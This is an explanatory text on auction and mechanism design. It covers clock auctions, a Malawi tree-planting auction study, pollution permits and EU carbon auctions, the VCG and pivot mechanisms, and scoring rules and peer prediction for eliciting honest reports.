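| Standard auction, rounds 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Standard auction, rounds 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Unfamiliar version, rounds 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| Unfamiliar version, rounds 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |

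These errors are large, since the winner of a standard auction would expect to make only about $4 with honest bidding. Li found a similar difference outside auctions, when students chose among four prizes in a random order of priority. When they submitted ranked lists in advance, 36% of games ended differently than they would have with honest rankings, compared with only 7% when they took turns picking.

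The results clearly favour the clock, but they don't show that Li's explanation is right, because a clock auction differs from a sealed one in several ways. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Zhang, 2026) discusses an experiment by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022) that separated these differences. In one version, people submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock run through the prices, with their bids as automatic exits. They couldn't change their bids while the clock ran, so this version is not obviously strategy-proof, but it still removed about half of the difference in errors between the two standard formats. Live bidding removed only another 12%, which could be due to chance. Seeing rivals leave accounted for almost 40%, although this information is of no use to a bidder who already knows what the prize is worth to her.

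Zhang suggests that a clock leads people to compare neighbouring bids. Suppose the farm with a cost of 6 is choosing between bids of 7 and 8. The choice matters only if the lowest rival bid falls between them, and then 7 wins a profitable job that 8 would lose. The same comparison favours 6 over 7, so the farm can reach the honest bid in small steps. With a clock, the farm faces this choice at every price. Zhang acknowledges that people who watched the clock may instead have learned from the feedback, and has proposed a further experiment but not yet run it.

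For a designer, knowing that a replay helps matters more than knowing why. A town that can't gather the farms in one room can still take sealed bids and run a few practice auctions in which the farms watch a clock resolve their bids.

### The work still has to be done

An auction can find the farm that would clean the river for the least money, but it can't make that farm do the work. If the town pays in advance, the winner can keep the money and do nothing. The town also couldn't learn the farms' cleaning costs from their bids, since a farm that doesn't intend to clean has no cleaning costs and can underbid every farm that does. Before anyone bids, the town therefore has to decide what the winner must do and how it will check.

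If an inspector can see whether the stretch is clean, the town can pay on completion. If the town has only a gauge, it faces the same hidden-effort problem as with the contractor, with the same chances of clean water (0.9 with the work and 0.3 without). Awarding the job to the farm that asks for the smallest bonus for clean water would then fail. A farm that can't be made to pay anything will accept *any* bonus, because it has a 30% chance of collecting it without doing the work. Competition would drive the bonus towards zero, and nobody would clean.

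The town should instead fix the bonus and let the farms bid for the contract. At a bonus of 20, a farm that works expects to earn 18 before costs, so the contract is worth 12, 10 and 7 to the three farms. A farm that does nothing expects to earn only 6, so all three would rather work. In a second-price auction, the farm with a cost of 6 wins, pays 10 for the contract and cleans the river. On average the town pays 18 − 10 = 8, the same as when it could watch the work.

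As with the contractor, this works only if the farm has enough cash at the start (here, 10) and is willing to bear the risk of a dirty year.

### Tree-planting contracts in Malawi

*Private Information and the Allocation of Land Use Subsidies in Malawi* (Jack, 2013) tested whether an auction finds better people for a job. The World Agroforestry Centre, a research organisation, wanted landholders in 23 villages in central Malawi to plant trees. Each contract supplied 50 seedlings for half an acre of the landholder's own land and paid for every tree still alive after six months and after one, two and three years.

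Jack randomly assigned 433 participants to an auction or a lottery. In the auction, 228 people named the lowest total payment they would accept for a contract. The lowest bidders won until the budget of about $7,500 ran out, and the first rejected bid, 12,000 Malawian kwacha (about $86), set the price for all 85 winners. Because nobody could win more than one contract, bidding honestly was the best strategy whatever others bid, as it is in an auction for a single job. The other 205 people received a take-it-or-leave-it offer of the same contract at the same price, and a lottery chose 91 of those who accepted. The two groups of contract holders therefore differed only in how Jack had selected them.

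After three years, the auction winners had about 5.2 more living trees per contract than the lottery winners (standard error 2.3), a third more. Averaged over all four counts, the difference was 3.9 trees, which is only weakly significant once Jack allows for the small number of villages. Monitors also gave the auction winners higher marks for looking after their fields, which suggests that they worked harder and didn't just own better land. About 24% of contract holders gave up within three years, at similar rates in both groups.

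Higher survival lowered the cost per surviving tree even though the programme paid by the tree, because each contract also had fixed costs of $125 for training, seedlings and monitoring. Each surviving tree cost $8.44 under the auction and $10.95 under the lottery. Under either method, a tree had stored only about $0.26 worth of carbon after three years, and the value of its carbon would exceed its cost only after 20 to 25 years.

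Only 37% of the bidders won contracts at 12,000 kwacha, and the median bid was 20,000, yet all but one of the people offered 12,000 accepted. Perhaps many bidders padded their bids, even though the enumerators had told them they would do best to bid the lowest price they would accept. Or perhaps people accepted an offer that was worse than it looked, since Jack estimates that the work would cost a household with spare land about 19,600 kwacha at market wages. She does not settle which explanation is right. Even if bidders padded their bids, the auction still picks the right people as long as the bids rank them in the right order.

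A lottery is also a weak benchmark for an auction. Jack used the lottery group to simulate choosing participants by their characteristics. With a full household survey and knowledge of how each characteristic affects tree survival, the organisation could have done at least as well as with the auction. But an organisation starting a programme rarely has that knowledge, and collecting it may cost more than running an auction.

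The auction also suited tree planting because few of these farmers would have planted without help, so a low bid mostly meant that someone could look after the trees cheaply. Jack warns that choosing the lowest bidders may change little when a programme pays people not to clear land. In Uganda, for example, the lowest bids might have come from owners who never meant to cut any trees.

### Selling permits to pollute

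A regulator can also use an auction to decide who should cut pollution. Suppose factories A, B and C each release 10 tonnes a year into the river, and cutting a tonne costs them 2, 5 and 9 respectively. The regulator wants to halve the total to 15 tonnes but doesn't know these costs. It auctions 15 permits, each allowing its holder to release one tonne. Buyers pay the highest rejected bid for each permit.

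A factory will pay for a permit only if cutting a tonne would cost it more. If all three bid honestly, C buys ten permits, B buys the remaining five and A buys none. The highest losing bids are B's other bids of 5, so the price is 5.

| | Tonnes cut | Cost of cutting | Permits bought | Paid for permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
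| Total | 15 | 45 | 15 | 75 |

If the regulator had ordered every factory to cut 5 tonnes, the cutting would have cost 10 + 25 + 45 = 80. The auction achieves the same reduction for 45, because the factories that can cut most cheaply do all the cutting.

The factories may still prefer the order. Under the auction they spend 120, including 75 on permits. The 75 goes to the public, so it isn't a loss to society, but it gives the factories a good reason to lobby for free permits. If the regulator gave each factory five permits and they traded at a price of 5, A would sell all of its permits to C. A would spend 20 on cutting and earn 25 from the sale, B would spend 25 on cutting, and C would pay 25 for permits. No factory would be worse off than under the order, and the cutting would still cost 45. If the factories can trade as easily as Coase assumed, making the permits free changes who gets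 the money but not who cuts.

Permits need inspections and fines, just as the cleaning contract did. They also work best when the location of the pollution doesn't matter. On a river it often does, and trading could leave one village with most of the pollution. Carbon dioxide mixes into the whole atmosphere, so a carbon market doesn't have this problem.

### Why large buyers ask for too little

Honest bidding is not a dominant strategy in the permit auction, although the auction resembles a second-price auction, where it is. B gets five permits at 5 each, which is no cheaper than cutting. If B had asked for only five permits instead of ten, the highest rejected bid would have been A's bid of 2. B would have got the same five permits for 10 instead of 25, and the regulator's revenue would have fallen from 75 to 30.

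A winner's own bid never sets the price it pays when there is a single item, but when there are several, a buyer's losing bid for one more permit can set the price of all the permits it wins. If a buyer is already sure of k permits and bidding for one more would raise the price by d, that bid costs it kd on top of the extra permit's price. Buyers therefore bid less for additional permits, which economists call *demand reduction*. The largest buyers gain the most from doing this because they save on the most permits.

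In this example, demand reduction only costs the regulator money, since the same factories make the cuts either way. But it can also give permits to a factory that could have cut for less. Suppose B's cost is 8 instead of 5. With honest bids, the price is 8 and C gains only 1 on each of its ten permits. If C asks for five, the price falls to 2 and it gains 7 on each, or 35 instead of 10. B then gets ten permits and cuts nothing, while C spends 9 each to cut five tonnes, which B could have cut for 8 each.

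Vickrey's remedy is to charge each buyer for the bids its purchases displace. With the original costs, C's ten permits displace five of B's bids at 5 and five of A's at 2, so C pays 35. B's five permits displace five of A's bids, so B pays 10. Asking for fewer permits no longer makes the remaining ones cheaper, so honest bidding is again a dominant strategy. But the regulator collects only 45, and C pays 3.5 per permit while B pays 2, which may be hard to defend in public.

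Lawrence Ausubel turned this rule into a clock auction in 2004. As the price rises, a buyer secures permits at the current price whenever the other buyers' demand falls below the number still needed to take the whole supply. At a price of 2, A drops out. B and C each still want ten of the 15 permits, so each secures five at that price. At 5, B stops bidding and C secures five more. C pays 35 in total and B pays 10, the same as with Vickrey's sealed bids.

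### The European carbon auctions

Since 2005, power stations and large factories in the European Union have had to hold an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The cap on new allowances shrinks over time. Governments give some away and sell the rest in uniform-price auctions on the European Energy Exchange (EEX). Bidders can enter sealed bids between nine and eleven in the morning, according to EEX's *Primary Auction Calendar* (2025). They can submit several bids, each with a price and a quantity.

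In 2025, the exchange held 213 auctions and sold 589 million allowances for about €43 billion, according to *EU carbon markets 2026* (2026), a report by ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator. Firms received another 492 million allowances free. The market price averaged €74 a tonne over the year.

An average of 24 bidders took part in each auction, and ten bidders bought almost 90% of the year's allowances. More than 10,000 installations need allowances, but most don't bid. ESMA attributes this mainly to a lack of expertise and to small or infrequent needs. Firms with no direct obligation to hold allowances bought 77% of those sold, often for firms that have one.

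So few large buyers may have an incentive to understate their demand, but on average they asked for 68% more allowances than were on sale. The resale market also limits their influence on the price. It traded 13.8 billion tonnes' worth of allowances in 2025, over 20 times the amount auctioned. If large buyers pushed the auction price well below the resale price, anyone else could bid slightly more and resell at a profit. ESMA found no significant problems with the market's integrity. None of this proves that bidders are honest, because auction records don't include the bids that buyers chose not to make.

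The supply is also less fixed than in the example with three factories. At the end of 2025 firms held a surplus of 1.02 billion allowances, nearly as many as the EU had issued that year. The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes* explains that the EU uses this figure to decide how many allowances to move into or out of a reserve. Expectations about such rules can move the price sharply, so a factory deciding whether to pay for cleaner equipment has to guess what politicians will do next. The price reached €90 in January 2026 and had fallen by 29% by March, as traders waited for a review of the scheme and conflicts in the Middle East raised energy prices.

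Emissions from the sectors in the scheme fell by 1.3% in 2025 and are now about half their 2005 level, according to European Commission figures in The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market cuts emissions more, but fossil fuel use rises*. Subsidies for wind and solar power, changes in fuel prices and recessions also affected emissions over those twenty years, so the fall since 2005 doesn't measure the scheme's effect alone. A price of €74 suggests that the cap is restraining some firms, since they wouldn't pay that much for permits they didn't need. But that price is the value of emitting one more tonne, so it doesn't show how much firms would have emitted without a cap.

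To estimate that number, researchers need a comparison group, like the Ugandan villages that didn't receive the offer. The EU did not choose which plants to cover by lottery, so the closest substitute is to compare covered plants with similar ones that are too small to be in the scheme. Even then, researchers can learn little about the largest power stations, which have no counterparts outside the scheme. The halving of emissions under the scheme therefore doesn't measure how much the scheme itself reduced them.

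## Choosing a shared project when values are private

An auction can give one factory ten permits and another factory none. A shared project is the same for everyone, so a group has to choose it even if some members would rather do without it. Suppose the three farms are considering a dam that would store water for dry summers. It costs 30, which they would split equally, and each farm knows only what the dam is worth to itself:

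| | Value of the dam | Share of the cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm 1 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Farm 2 | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| Farm 3 | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| Total | 33 | 30 | 3 |

The dam is worth more than it costs, so building it is efficient. But a majority vote would reject it, because farms 2 and 3 would each pay more than they gain.

The regulator could instead ask each farm what the dam is worth to it, and build if the answers add up to more than 30. If the others are honest, farm 2 can stop the dam by claiming a value of 5, which saves it 1, and farm 3 can stop it by claiming 2, which saves it 4. Farm 1 can guess this, so it claims 50. It would make the same claim if the dam were worth only 11 to it, although the dam would then be a waste of money.

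Charging each farm the value it claims doesn't solve the problem, because each farm then has a reason to understate its value. Farm 1 could claim 16 instead of 18, still get the dam and save 2. If all the farms understate their values, the total falls below 30. Samuelson had this temptation in mind when he made his conjecture about shared goods.

### Paying for a changed decision

Edward Clarke (1971) and Theodore Groves (1973) found a way to get people to report their private values honestly. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, this surprised most economists. Their method extends the idea behind Vickrey's auctions, so economists call it the *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* (VCG) mechanism.

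Each agent reports what every possible decision is worth to it, after paying its share of the cost. Let vⱼ(x) be agent j's reported value for decision x. The regulator chooses the decision x\* with the highest total reported value, and agent i pays

pᵢ = maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x\*).

The first term is the most the other agents could have had if the regulator had ignored agent i. The second is what they get from the regulator's actual decision. Agent i therefore pays for any loss its report causes the others.

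To see why honesty is a dominant strategy, let uᵢ(x) be agent i's true value for decision x. Its final payoff is

uᵢ(x\*) − pᵢ = [uᵢ(x\*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x\*)] − maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x).

The agent's report can't affect the last term, so the agent wants the decision that maximises the bracket. The regulator picks the decision that maximises vᵢ(x) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x). If the agent reports honestly, this sum is the same as the bracket, so no other report can lead to a better decision for the agent, whatever the others report.

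With honest reports, the regulator builds the dam, and the farms pay these amounts on top of their cost shares:

| | Total net value to the other two | Decision without this farm | Extra payment | Final payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm 1 | −5 | No dam | 5 | 3 |
| Farm 2 | 4 | Dam | 0 | −1 |
| Farm 3 | 7 | Dam | 0 | −4 |

Only farm 1 changed the decision, so only farm 1 pays. An agent whose report changes the decision is *pivotal*, and this version of VCG is called the *pivot mechanism*. Farm 3 could stop the dam by claiming a net value below −7, but it would then be pivotal and pay 7 to avoid a loss of 4. If the dam's net value to farm 1 were only 3, building the dam would be inefficient. Farm 1 could still get it built by exaggerating, but it would pay 5 for a gain of 3.

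The proof assumes that the dam's value to a farm doesn't depend on how much money the farm has left. It also relies on the payments. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that if a vote without payments can have three or more outcomes and people may rank them in any order, honesty is a dominant strategy for everyone only when one person dictates the result.

### The money left over

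The regulator collects 35 for a dam that costs 30. If it throws away the extra 5, the farms end up with 3 − 1 − 4 = −2 in total. They would have been better off without the dam, even though building it was the efficient decision.

Giving the 5 to farms 2 and 3, at 2.5 each, would encourage them to understate their values, because farm 1's payment depends on what they report. If farm 3 claims a value of 4 instead of 6, the regulator still builds the dam, but farm 1 now pays 7 and farm 3 gets 3.5. Farm 2 can gain in the same way by claiming 7 instead of 9. If both farms do this, the reports add up to 18 + 7 + 4 = 29, and the regulator doesn't build the dam.

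The regulator could give the money to a village in another valley. The farms would then have no reason to lie and nothing would go to waste, although the farms as a group would still lose 2.

Another version of VCG charges each farm the cost of the dam minus the total value the other farms report. Farm 1 pays 30 − 15 = 15, farm 2 pays 6 and farm 3 pays 3. Honesty is still a dominant strategy, and now every farm gains 3. But the payments total only 24, so somebody else has to provide the other 6.

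### Why no payment rule balances

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the 1970s that no mechanism can always make the efficient decision, make honesty a dominant strategy and balance its budget all at once.

For example, suppose a shared project has a net value of a to farm 1 and b to farm 2, where a and b can each be any number from −3 to 3. The project is efficient when a + b is above zero.

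For a given report b from farm 2, farm 1's payment can depend only on whether the project goes ahead. If two of its reports led to the same decision but different payments, farm 1 would always choose the cheaper one. Farm 1 wants the project when a is larger than the extra amount it would pay if the project went ahead. The decision is efficient only if farm 1 wants the project exactly when a is larger than −b, so the extra amount must be −b. Farm 1 therefore pays some amount F(b) without the project and F(b) − b with it. Similarly, farm 2 pays G(a) without the project and G(a) − a with it.

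For the payments to sum to zero, F(b) + G(a) must equal 0 when the project doesn't go ahead and a + b when it does. Now consider the cases where each farm's net value is either 1 or −2:

- both values are 1, so the project goes ahead and F(1) + G(1) = 2;
- both are −2, so it doesn't, and F(−2) + G(−2) = 0;
- one is 1 and the other is −2, so it doesn't, and F(1) + G(−2) = 0 and F(−2) + G(1) = 0.

Adding the first two equations gives F(1) + G(1) + F(−2) + G(−2) = 2. Adding the last two gives 0 for the same sum, which is a contradiction.

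### Giving part of the money back

A designer can still return some of the money, using a method Ruggiero Cavallo proposed in 2006. For each agent, the designer uses only the others' reports to calculate the smallest total revenue that any report from this agent could have produced. The agent's refund is that amount divided by the number of agents. Its own report can't affect its refund, so it has no new reason to lie. The refunds can't add up to more than the revenue, because each is an equal share of an amount no larger than the revenue.

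Suppose the three farms jointly own a pump that only one of them can use, and it is worth 12 to farm 1, 9 to farm 2 and 6 to farm 3. In a second-price auction, farm 1 wins and pays 9. If farm 1 had bid nothing, the revenue would have been 6, so it gets back a third of that, which is 2. The revenue would also have been 6 if farm 2 had bid nothing, so farm 2 gets 2 as well. Farm 3 could not have brought the revenue below 9 with any bid, so it gets a third of 9, which is 3. In total, the farms get back 7 of the 9.

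The refunds can be much smaller. If the pump were worth nothing to farm 3, the farms would recover only 3 of the 9. Mingyu Guo and Vincent Conitzer therefore looked for the refund rule that guarantees the largest share of the revenue whatever the bids. With ten bidders for one item, their rule always returns at least 98% of the revenue, compared with at least 80% under Cavallo's. Refunds work better in larger groups because a single bidder has less influence on the price.

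For the dam, however, Cavallo's refund is zero, because each farm could have made a report that brought the revenue down to zero. For example, if farm 2 had reported a value of 15, farms 2 and 3 together would have wanted the dam even without farm 1, so nobody would have paid anything extra. The regulator can return money only if it can rule out such reports. If everyone knew that the dam could not be worth more than 12 to farm 2, the revenue could not have been less than 2, and farm 2 could get back a third of that minimum.

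### Making honesty best on average

The budget can balance if the designer accepts a weaker guarantee of honesty, as Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, and independently Kenneth Arrow, showed in 1979. In their mechanism, each agent pays for the average effect of its report on the others, given how likely their possible values are. This payment depends only on the agent's own report, so the others can receive the money without affecting that agent's incentives.

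Suppose two farms are considering a small project. Its net value to each is 3 or −2, with equal probability, and neither farm knows the other's value. The project is efficient unless both values are −2. A farm that reports 3 instead of −2 makes the project go ahead even if the other farm doesn't want it. That happens half the time and costs the other farm 2, so the average cost is 1. The rule is therefore that a farm that reports 3 pays the other farm 1. The expected payoffs, if the other farm is honest, are:

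| | Honest report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| Net value of 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Net value of −2 | −0.5 | −2.5 |

Honesty is an equilibrium, the decision is always efficient, and the money stays between the two farms.

But honesty is no longer a dominant strategy. If a farm with a value of 3 learns that its neighbour will also report 3, it does better by reporting −2, because the project still goes ahead and the farm gets 4 instead of 3. The regulator must also know the probabilities. If the farms think that a value of 3 has a probability above two thirds, a payment of 1 no longer keeps them honest.

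### When any farm can refuse

The bottom row of the table shows another weakness of the mechanism. A farm with a value of −2 expects to lose 0.5, so it would prefer to stay out if that stopped the project. Farm 3 has the same objection to the dam.

A larger payment can't fix this. A reluctant farm will join only if the payment is at least 2, which is what the project costs that farm. But any payment above 1.5 makes keen farms lie. At a payment of 2, a keen farm expects 2 if it is honest and 2.5 if it pretends to be reluctant. No other balanced scheme that treats the farms alike can solve this, because no money can change hands between the farms when both make the same report.

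The problem gets worse as groups grow. Mailath and Postlewaite showed in 1990 that if everybody must agree to a shared project, the probability of funding it falls towards zero as the number of agents rises. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows the project could make them all better off. In a larger group, each person's honest report has less effect on the outcome, but pretending to be reluctant still saves them money. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences sees this as a reason for governments to pay for such projects through taxes, which people can't refuse.

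### A buyer and a seller

The same conflict arises in ordinary trade. In Myerson's example of a single sale, every even-handed way of bargaining loses some good trades. In 1983, he and Mark Satterthwaite proved much more generally that when a buyer's and a seller's values are private and independent, and their possible ranges overlap, no mechanism can make every worthwhile trade happen without an outside subsidy if both are free to walk away.

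VCG shows why a subsidy is needed. Suppose an object is worth w to the seller and a higher amount, v, to the buyer. Under VCG, the buyer pays w and the seller receives v. Both report their values honestly, and each gains v − w. The mediator loses v − w, which is the entire gain from the trade. By the reasoning behind revenue equivalence, any other mechanism in which every worthwhile trade happens must leave the two traders at least as well off on average, so it needs at least as large a subsidy.

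Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades have to fail. Suppose both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In a double auction with trades at the midpoint of the two prices, there is an equilibrium in which

- the seller asks for 2w/3 + 1/4, or w if w is above 3/4;
- the buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/12, or v if v is below 1/4.

The buyer and seller trade only when the buyer's value v exceeds the seller's value w by at least 1/4. For example, if the object is worth 0.5 to the seller and 0.7 to the buyer, she asks for 0.583 and he bids 0.55, so they don't trade.

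To work out the loss, let d be the difference v − w. Its density is 1 − d for values from 0 to 1. The average gain if every worthwhile trade happened would be

∫₀¹ d(1 − d) dd = 1/6.

The average gain in this equilibrium is

∫ d(1 − d) dd from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64,

which is about 84% of what is possible. Only 56% of the worthwhile trades happen, but the ones that fail are those with the least to gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no mechanism without a subsidy can do better.

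This qualifies Coase's argument that people can bargain their way to an efficient outcome. It also means a government can't count on resale to correct a badly run auction, since the bidder who values the asset most may fail to buy it from the winner. The problem shrinks in large markets for private goods, because one trader's bid has little effect on the price. But the result about large groups shows that adding participants doesn't solve the problem for shared projects.

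### Honest reporting in the laboratory

In the first well-controlled test of the pivot mechanism, participants rarely reported their true values, even though honesty is a dominant strategy, which should make the mechanism easy to play. The experimenters gave participants in groups of five or ten a positive or negative value for a project and explained the rules (Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac, 2000, *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*). *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design* (Healy, 2005) reports that only about 10% of their answers were honest and that 13 of 20 participants never gave their true value. Attiyeh and colleagues had not expected such a large failure and could not explain it.

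In *Can the Pivotal Mechanism Induce Truth-Telling?*, Mori and Kawagoe (2001) suggested that the cause was that lying usually makes little difference. If farms 2 and 3 are honest, farm 1 gets the dam and pays 5 whether it reports a net value of 6, 8 or 80. Farm 3 gets the same result from any report above −7. A lie can leave a participant worse off in other circumstances, but the participant may never encounter them, so experience doesn't teach people to be honest.

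Homma, Wakayama and colleagues (2017) tested this explanation in *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism* by giving some participants detailed payoff tables. The tables raised the share of honest reports from 16% to 47%, but more than half of the reports were still dishonest.

A better test is to change the mechanism so that every lie leaves the liar worse off. If the regulator were choosing the height of a dam instead of whether to build it, a small exaggeration would change the height slightly and leave the farm a little worse off. *Secure Implementation Experiments* (Cason et al., 2006) compared the two kinds of mechanism. Both players were honest in about half of the pairs under the pivot mechanism and in 81% under the version with a variable project.

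These mechanisms also differ in their Nash equilibria. In *Secure Implementation*, Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) note that a mechanism can make honesty dominant and still have other equilibria that lead to the wrong decision. The pivot mechanism has many of these, while the variable version in the experiment had only the honest equilibrium. The results therefore don't show whether people lied because lying did not lower their payoff or because they had settled into another equilibrium.

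Healy tested five mechanisms for funding a shared good whose amount could vary, using groups of five people who each knew only their own values. About half of the decisions under VCG were honest. Most of the dishonest ones did not change the liar's own payoff, given what the rest of the group was doing. VCG still produced the highest efficiency of the five, partly because behavior under some of the other mechanisms never stabilized. The share of honest reports can therefore understate how well a mechanism works.

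Homma and colleagues compared the pivot mechanism with a much simpler scheme. Pairs of students at the Tokyo Institute of Technology decided whether to fund a project that cost 20 and was worth 9 to one student and 13 to the other. Under the simpler scheme, each student offered a contribution. The project went ahead if the offers covered its cost, and otherwise both kept their money, as on Kickstarter. Under the pivot mechanism, each paid 10 for the project plus any pivot payment. If both report honestly, the student with the higher value pays an extra 1 and gains 2 overall, while the other loses 1. The extra payment uses up half of the project's total gain of 2. All the students saw payoff tables instead of an explanation of the rules.

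When the students knew each other's values, 74% of the low-value students and 82% of the high-value students chose a dominant strategy under the pivot mechanism. Some students may have lied out of generosity. In 70 of the 400 choices by low-value students, the student claimed 10 instead of 9, which saved the partner the extra payment at no loss to the student.

The project went ahead in 79% of cases with voluntary contributions and in at least 92% with the pivot mechanism. Homma and colleagues found no significant difference between these rates, but they tested each round separately with only 20 pairs per scheme, too few to detect a gap of this size reliably. The students earned significantly more with voluntary contributions, because no money was lost.

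When each student knew only their own value, voluntary contributions funded the project 26% of the time. The pivot mechanism got it built significantly more often, although the students' total earnings were not significantly different. The published version of *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism* leaves out this comparison and recommends voluntary contributions for practical use. That advice may suit three neighbours who know how much each of them values a project, but it is less convincing for a city, where nobody knows what the project is worth to everyone else.

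### Why public bodies rarely use it

A regulator who wanted to use the pivot mechanism for the dam would have to get the farms to accept it. Farms 2 and 3 would get −1 and −4 under the mechanism, and 0 under a majority vote that rejects the dam. They know this when they choose between the two procedures, so two of the three farms would choose the vote. Farms 2 and 3 might agree to the pivot mechanism if they had to choose before learning their values, or if they expected to use it for many projects and to win some of them. An authority could also impose it, but would have to explain to farm 3 why it must pay 10 for a dam worth 6 to it, and to farm 1 why it owes an extra 5 that can't go towards the dam.

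Better cost shares would reduce both complaints. If the farms paid 16, 8 and 6 instead of 10 each, their net values would be 2, 1 and 0, so no farm would lose and none would be pivotal. The regulator can't base the shares on what the farms report, because the farms would then lie to lower their shares. But it could use something anyone can check, such as how much land each farm irrigates, if that is a good guide to what the dam is worth to each farm.

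The mechanism also assumes that every farm can put a price on the dam and afford any payment the mechanism requires. Two farms can defeat the mechanism by lying together, even though neither could gain by lying alone. In *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, Rothkopf (2007) argues that researchers should stop putting dominant-strategy honesty ahead of such practical concerns. The experiments partly support him, since many people don't play the dominant strategy anyway.

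These objections matter less when a company is selling something. Facebook uses VCG to allocate advertising space, according to *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism*. The company keeps the payments, so it doesn't have to balance a budget among the bidders, and an advertiser that wins no space pays nothing.

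## Getting honest reports that nobody can check

Every fine and bonus on the river depends on a report of whether a stretch is clean. Suppose the regulator has no gauge and must rely on hired inspectors. Unlike a farm bidding for a job, an inspector from another valley has no stake in what she reports, so she has no reason to lie, but she also has no reason to go and look. The regulator has to pay for her reports in a way that gives her a reason to look.

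### When the truth comes out later

Sometimes the regulator can check a report just by waiting. If divers will survey the riverbed in spring, the regulator can ask an inspector in autumn how likely a stretch is to be clean, and pay her after the survey. A *scoring rule* is a formula that turns a forecast and the outcome into a payment. It is *proper* if the forecaster expects the highest payment when she states the probability she believes.

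The obvious rule is to pay her the probability she gave to whatever turned out to be true, but this isn't proper. If she believes there is a 0.7 chance that the stretch is clean, she expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 by saying so and 0.70 by claiming to be certain. The quadratic rule instead pays

1 − (x − q)²,

where q is her forecast and x is 1 if the stretch is clean and 0 if it is dirty. If she believes the probability is p, her expected payment is

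1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on what she reports, and it is zero when q = p. If she believes the probability is 0.7, she expects 0.79 from reporting 0.7, 0.75 from reporting 0.5 and 0.70 from reporting 1. The logarithmic rule, which pays the logarithm of the probability she gave to the true outcome, is also proper. It is much harsher on confident mistakes, because the penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

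A proper rule also rewards effort. Suppose half of all stretches are clean and an inspector who visits one judges it correctly with probability 0.8. Without a visit, she can only report 0.5, which earns her 0.75. With a visit, she can report 0.8 or 0.2 and expect to earn 0.84. The regulator can multiply the payments until the extra 0.09 covers the cost of her trip.

These figures assume that she cares only about her average pay. If her satisfaction were the square root of her pay, as the contractor's was, she would say about 0.65 when she believed 0.7, because a forecast closer to 0.5 makes her pay vary less. *Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians* (Offerman et al., 2009) shows how to correct forecasts for people's attitudes to risk, and tests the method on beliefs about share prices. People's reported probabilities didn't add up properly, and the correction reduced this problem but didn't remove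 it.

If the divers never come, the regulator has no outcome to score the reports against. It can still compare one inspector's report with another's, which is the idea behind peer prediction.

### Paying inspectors to agree

Suppose the regulator sends two inspectors to the same stretch and pays each 1 if their reports match. Each is right with probability 0.8, their mistakes are independent, and half of all stretches are clean. If both are honest, their reports match when both are right or both are wrong, with probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If one lies while the other is honest, their reports match with probability only 0.32, so neither can gain by lying alone.

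But if both always say "clean", their reports always match, and each gets 1 without visiting the river. This is also a Nash equilibrium, and economists call it *uninformative* because the reports don't depend on what anyone saw.

Honesty isn't an equilibrium when most stretches are clean. Suppose 90% are. Out of 1,000 stretches, an inspector would see dirt on 80 of the 100 dirty ones and, by mistake, on 180 of the 900 clean ones. So when she sees dirt, there is only an 80/260, or 31%, chance that the stretch is dirty. An honest colleague will say "clean" with a probability of 62%, so she does better by saying "clean" too. The regulator then loses the reports it needs most, those of unexpected dirt.

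### Subtracting agreement that means nothing

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) solves both problems by giving each person several tasks. The method is meant for settings such as online workers labelling images, or students marking one another's assignments in courses too large for the teachers to mark. A lazy marker could call every assignment good, just as a lazy inspector could call every stretch clean.

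Suppose inspectors Carla and Dan both visit stretch 1. Carla also visits stretch 2, and Dan visits stretch 3. For her report on stretch 1, Carla gets 1 if it matches Dan's, but she loses 1 if her report on stretch 2 matches his report on stretch 3. Stretches 2 and 3 are unrelated, so the deduction measures how often the inspectors would agree anyway.

If half of all stretches are clean, honest inspectors agree 68% of the time about the same stretch and 50% of the time about different ones. Each expects 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. If both always say "clean", they agree about everything and get 1 − 1 = 0. An inspector who tosses a coin also expects 0, even if she weights the coin to match the true share of clean stretches. In general, when a share π of the stretches is clean and both inspectors are right with probability a, honesty earns

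2(2a − 1)²π(1 − π).

The deduction also restores honesty when 90% of stretches are clean. An honest colleague calls 74% of them clean, mistakes included, so a report of "clean" brings an average deduction of 0.74 and a report of "dirty" only 0.26. Carla's expected pay from a report is then:

| | She says "clean" | She says "dirty" |
|---|---|---|
| She saw a clean stretch | 0.78 − 0.74 = 0.04 | 0.22 − 0.26 = −0.04 |
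| She saw a dirty stretch | 0.62 − 0.74 = −0.12 | 0.38 − 0.26 = 0.12 |

This works only if each report counts once towards a match and once towards a deduction. If the regulator used Carla's report on stretch 2 only for the deduction, she would call that stretch dirty to avoid matching Dan.

Honest work now pays more than guessing, but not by much. If a visit costs an inspector 0.9, the regulator has to multiply the payments by more than 5 when half the stretches are clean, and by almost 14 when 90% are. The reward for looking shrinks towards zero as dirt becomes rarer. Some payments are also negative, which is a problem for inspectors who have no cash. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding 1 to each payment, but this makes the scheme more expensive.

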